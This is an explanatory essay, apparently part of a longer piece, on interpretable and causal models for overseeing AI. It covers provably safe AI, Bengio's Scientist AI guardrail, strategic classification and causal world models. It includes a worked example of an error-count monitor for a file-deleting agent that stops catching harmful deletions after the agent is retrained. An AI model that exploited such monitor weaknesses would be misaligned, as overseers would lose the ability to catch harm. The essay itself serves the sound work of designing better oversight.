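Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others making serious decisions should use readable models from the start, because using opaque models and explaining them afterwards perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where one mistake matters little. It also warns about a case from the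 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. With a readable model, people could check how it turns measurements into a rating.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence is to build it so that it provably meets human-written requirements. The AI itself could stay opaque, as long as it supplied a proof that each action it recommended was safe. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it. The proof would concern a formal model of the physical, digital and social systems that the action affects, so it would be reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate.

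*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes overseeing AI with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. Without a world model, the verifier could check that a medical program never prints a dose above 50 milligrams, but not that its doses do not harm patients.

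Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. An opaque simulator is near the bottom. Above it are causal models that an AI generates and people test against published science, then causal models that experts have fully audited, then models that someone has formally verified against the laws of physics. They say the world model should ideally be interpretable, because people must be able to trust that it is correct.

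### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that explains the world and has no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would generate many causal theories and give each a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A neural network would then answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions with these weights. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and the probability of serious harm is 0.1% under the first and 20% under the second. The average is about 10%, whereas an ordinary program might use only the first theory and allow the action.

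Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable, since short causal mechanisms resemble the explanations that scientists write. They expect much of the network's reasoning to remain unreadable, although users could ask it for more detailed explanations. They also accept that the search may miss the best theory, because it can evaluate only the theories it has tried. They would therefore include every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that the search at least covers the known ones.

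Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since advanced the theory by setting out requirements for the predictor. Its training data would separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true", and it would have to answer questions about interventions, including what would happen if someone released its own prediction. The paper leaves open the algorithm for preparing the data and doesn't test whether current training methods are good enough.

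Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, they group possible predictors by training score and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after its release.

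This theorem covers hidden goals, not honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Confounding is one reason the data might not. Suppose the data contained only the barometer and storm records from earlier. The theory that a falling barometer causes storms would fit them as well as the true theory, but describing the true theory might take 10 more bits because it has an extra variable, air pressure. The false theory would then get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the true one. If these were the only two theories, the system would assign 99.9% probability to the theory that a falling barometer causes storms.

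A real Scientist AI would also have physics textbooks and experimental results, which would easily correct this mistake. Bengio and colleagues assume that growing data will eventually reveal everything about the true causal model that observable facts can reveal, and that the mechanisms behind future events are already at work in past ones. These assumptions are plausible for barometers but harder to defend for the effects of a new kind of AI system, on which nobody has yet run experiments.

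### Objections to proofs about the world

Critics of provable safety doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate over a wide range of conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that physics alone can't show, for example, whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Gaps in our knowledge of biology, economics and psychology are likely to cause trouble much sooner than gaps in physics.

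A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The overseer also needs a trustworthy value for ε, and a hidden confounder can make the model's estimate of ε far too low.

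Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must live in a world that someone can model accurately. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for all of it. This keeps the model readable but makes the system more cautious. If the list allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car may have to drive very slowly to be provably safe.

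Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is the best argument for readable world models, because people can dispute an assumption once they can see it, though making it explicit doesn't make it true.

### What different oversight tasks require

| Task | Example | What the overseer needs to know |
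|---|---|---|
| Auditing a rule | Does this program use a defendant's postcode? | How the model computes its output |
| Flagging unusual cases | Which of today's payments need a second look? | That its predictions will stay accurate |
| Forecasting an action | What will happen if the AI doubles the dose? | The effect of the intervention |
| Setting incentives | Will rewarding a high test score make people more skilled? | What people will change, and what that will affect |

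A readable model is close to ideal for an audit because anyone can see whether the formula includes postcode, although they can't tell from the formula which other inputs are proxies for it.

An overseer can use a symptom to flag cases. Smoke doesn't cause fires, but a smoke alarm works well because most fires produce smoke. The alarm becomes less useful if people furnish their homes with materials that burn with little smoke. Its owner therefore needs to know that the link between smoke and fire will last, which can't be learned by studying the alarm.

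A world model must be right about interventions to forecast what an action will do, even when a
 proof is built on it. Suppose the safety specification for a weather-control machine is that the chance of a storm must stay below 20%, and the world model is the storm formula. The machine proposes to hold the barometer's mercury up. The formula gives a 12% chance of a storm when the mercury is up, so the verifier correctly proves that the plan meets the specification under that model. The real chance with the mercury held up is 26%, so the plan fails even though every step of the proof is valid and anyone can read the world model.

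### A monitor that relies on a symptom

Even a monitor that only flags cases can fail when the system it watches changes. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its file storage and wants to stop it from deleting files that people still need. Among 10,000 past jobs, 100 included a harmful deletion. When the agent misunderstands how a folder is organised, it tends to delete the wrong files and also to trigger error messages. As a result, 90 of the 100 harmful jobs produced more than ten errors, compared with only 5% of the harmless ones. An analyst turns this into a rule:

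If a job produces more than ten errors, hold its deletions until a person has reviewed them.

The developers then release a new version of the agent. Customers had complained about the error messages, so the developers trained it to avoid commands that trigger them. It misunderstands folders as often as before and still attempts 100 harmful deletions in 10,000 jobs.

| Per 10,000 jobs | Old agent | New agent |
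|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs with more than ten errors | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless jobs with more than ten errors | 495 | 50 |
| Jobs held for review | 585 | 60 |
| Harmful jobs that get through | 10 | 90 |

The rule is as easy to read as ever, but it now misses nine times as many harmful jobs. A manager who looked only at the number of held jobs would think the agent had become much safer.

The agent's confusion caused the errors, and the new training removed the errors but not the confusion. If the developers had labelled the folders more clearly instead, both errors and harmful deletions would have fallen. The overseer can't tell from the rule whether a change that reduces errors will also reduce harmful deletions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar danger when a specification uses a stand-in for harm that is easier to measure. The stand-in may track harm closely in ordinary conditions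 but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. In this example, errors stopped tracking harmful deletions although nobody was trying to get past the monitor.

A better rule might hold any job that would delete a file someone had opened in the past month. Training the agent to avoid error messages would not weaken this rule, though it could still fail to protect files that people need but rarely open.

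### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

People also respond to the rules used to judge them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish responses that improve the outcome from those that only improve the score. They imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages applicants to become more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers, but if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, it produces more contributions without more skill. The company's hiring records could look the same in both cases.

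They define the improvement from a rule as

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

and call the response gaming if this is zero or less.

A rule based on a symptom of the outcome can lead to improvement as well as gaming, so an overseer can't simply prevent gaming by removing every input that isn't a cause. Miller and colleagues show this with an example that can be applied to exams. Suppose studying raises skill, skill raises the exam score, and a college rewards only the score. Each student chooses an amount of extra study s and a total rise t in the score, and gains t minus the effort required. If the effort is ½(s² + t²), the best choice is s = 0 and t = 1, so students raise their scores without studying. If studying also makes it easier to raise the score, the effort might be s² − st + ½t². The best choice is then s = 1 and t = 2, and skill rises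 by 1 on average, even though the college's rule is the same.

Their main theorem shows how much causal knowledge good incentives require. Suppose an analyst knows which variables are directly linked but not which way the arrows point, and has a procedure that always finds a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. The analyst can then find the direction of every arrow by using the procedure once per link. For a link between A and B, the analyst uses it to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the procedure reports that there is no such rule.

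The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. The assumption fails if, for instance, the cause only makes the effect more variable. Miller and colleagues prove that it holds for a broad class of additive noise models.

Observational data usually can't determine the direction of every causal arrow, so no procedure can always find good incentives from such data alone. A designer may still succeed in a particular case, through luck or by already knowing the one causal fact that matters. But a plausible guess can be wrong. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive.

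Later work complicates the distinction between causes and symptoms. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it may be meaningless to call a recorded feature causal or non-causal when the data don't record why it changes. For example, a student can raise an exam score by studying or by cheating, and the college sees only the score. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) develops a learning method that accounts for both how people change their features and how those changes affect the outcome.

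### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This holds however developers built or trained the agent.

The barometer story shows how the proof works. Suppose a ship's captain gains 1 by sailing in calm weather, loses 1 by sailing in a storm and gets 0 by staying in port. The captain should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 50%. Someone has interfered with the weather. With probability q, they have forced the air pressure down, which leads to a storm 90% of the time. Otherwise, they have prevented any storm. The captain has no instruments but knows these probabilities. The chance of a storm is 0.9q, so a captain who always chooses correctly will stop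 sailing once q passes 5/9. An observer who sees the captain switch at 5/9 can divide 0.5 by 5/9 to recover 0.9, the probability that forcing the pressure down leads to a storm.

If someone instead forces the barometer's mercury down, the chance of a storm stays at 26% and the captain sails. A captain who trusted the storm formula would put the chance at 65% and stay in port. So the captain's choices across all these situations contain the causal facts that the formula lacks.

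Richens and Everitt generalise this to any number of variables. From the best decisions under all such mixtures of interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's reward. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed and decides well under every mixture of "local" interventions, including interventions on variables it can't see. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at some value.
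- The agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect its reward, just as the captain's choice doesn't alter the weather.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

A further theorem covers real agents, which make mistakes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstructed probabilities are off by an amount roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these changes.

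The assumption about the agent's decisions excludes many of the AI systems that most need oversight, because an agent that runs software or trades shares changes the world it acts in. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this assumption. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that pursue goals in an environment, and suggests recovering their world models to find faults in their behaviour. It also proves that an agent that only looks one step ahead can act perfectly without knowing how its environment responds to its actions.

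Richens and Everitt's theorem says that an agent that can adapt to interventions must have learned a causal model. It doesn't imply that an accurate or readable model is causal, which matters for oversight. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity is consistent with the theorem, because predicting well under familiar conditions is a much weaker ability than adapting to interventions. The theorem also doesn't remove the need for good data. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, the agent can't learn to adapt either.

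Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge. They suggest that people could extract a readable causal model from such an AI by observing its decisions under many interventions. If someone had confirmed that the AI's decisions were good under those interventions, the model would have experimental support that a formula fitted to hospital records lacks.

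### Checks an overseer can demand

Before relying on a readable model, an overseer can ask its developers to state which terms they interpret causally and what they assume about each. For the file monitor, the developers would have to write down that error messages accompany harmful deletions and will keep doing so. Someone planning to retrain the agent might then notice that the plan conflicts with this assumption. Software can check some assumptions during use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that monitors whether it is still in the conditions its world model covers and switches to a backup system if it isn't.

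The overseer can also ask for rival models that fit the data about as well, and compare their forecasts for the proposed action. If the forecasts differ on whether the action is dangerous, the data aren't enough to settle the question. Averaging the forecasts, as a Scientist AI would, is safer than picking one, and for severe harms the overseer may prefer to act on the worst forecast. The rivals should include some with hidden common causes that experts consider plausible, since models fitted to the same confounded records can all make the same wrong forecast.

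The most informative check is to hold back the results of some interventions and see whether the model predicts them. The company could have tested its file monitor by suppressing the error messages in a copy of its storage and counting how many harmful deletions the monitor still caught. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen tests, an overseer can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of tests of that kind, because a model that failed 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result covers only the kinds of intervention tested. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's record over a million miles may stop being a good guide if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Where experiments are impossible, invariant causal prediction across hospitals or time periods is a weaker substitute.

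Finally, developers should state the population and range of inputs a model is meant for, the decisions it may inform, and the changes that require a new test. Readability can make these limits easier to forget, since the people who could see a house-price model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes about an unusual apartment. For the file monitor, the stated limits would include the agent's version, and the company would repeat its tests before using the monitor on a new version.
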